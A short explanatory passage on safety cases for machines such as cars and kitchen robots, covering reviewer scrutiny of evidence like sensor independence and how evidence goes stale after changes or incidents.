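The main weakness of this method is that the people who use it usually want to conclude that the machine is safe. They may leave out a hazard they haven't thought of, or support a claim with evidence that only seems relevant. The method's explicit structure makes it easier for an independent reviewer to look for such gaps. For instance, if a manufacturer claims that a car is safe because an attacker would have to fool three sensors, the reviewer can ask for evidence that the sensors fail independently. The results of Cheng and colleagues suggest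 testing this by disturbing one sensor at a time and checking whether the car still detects a pedestrian.

Evidence can also go out of date. A new camera, a retrained model or an unexpected type of accident may undermine a claim that was sound when the robot went on sale. A good safety case therefore specifies which later events would show that a claim is false, and what the manufacturer will do if one occurs. For the chopping board, a single report of a scorched board should be enough to make the manufacturer re-examine the safety argument.
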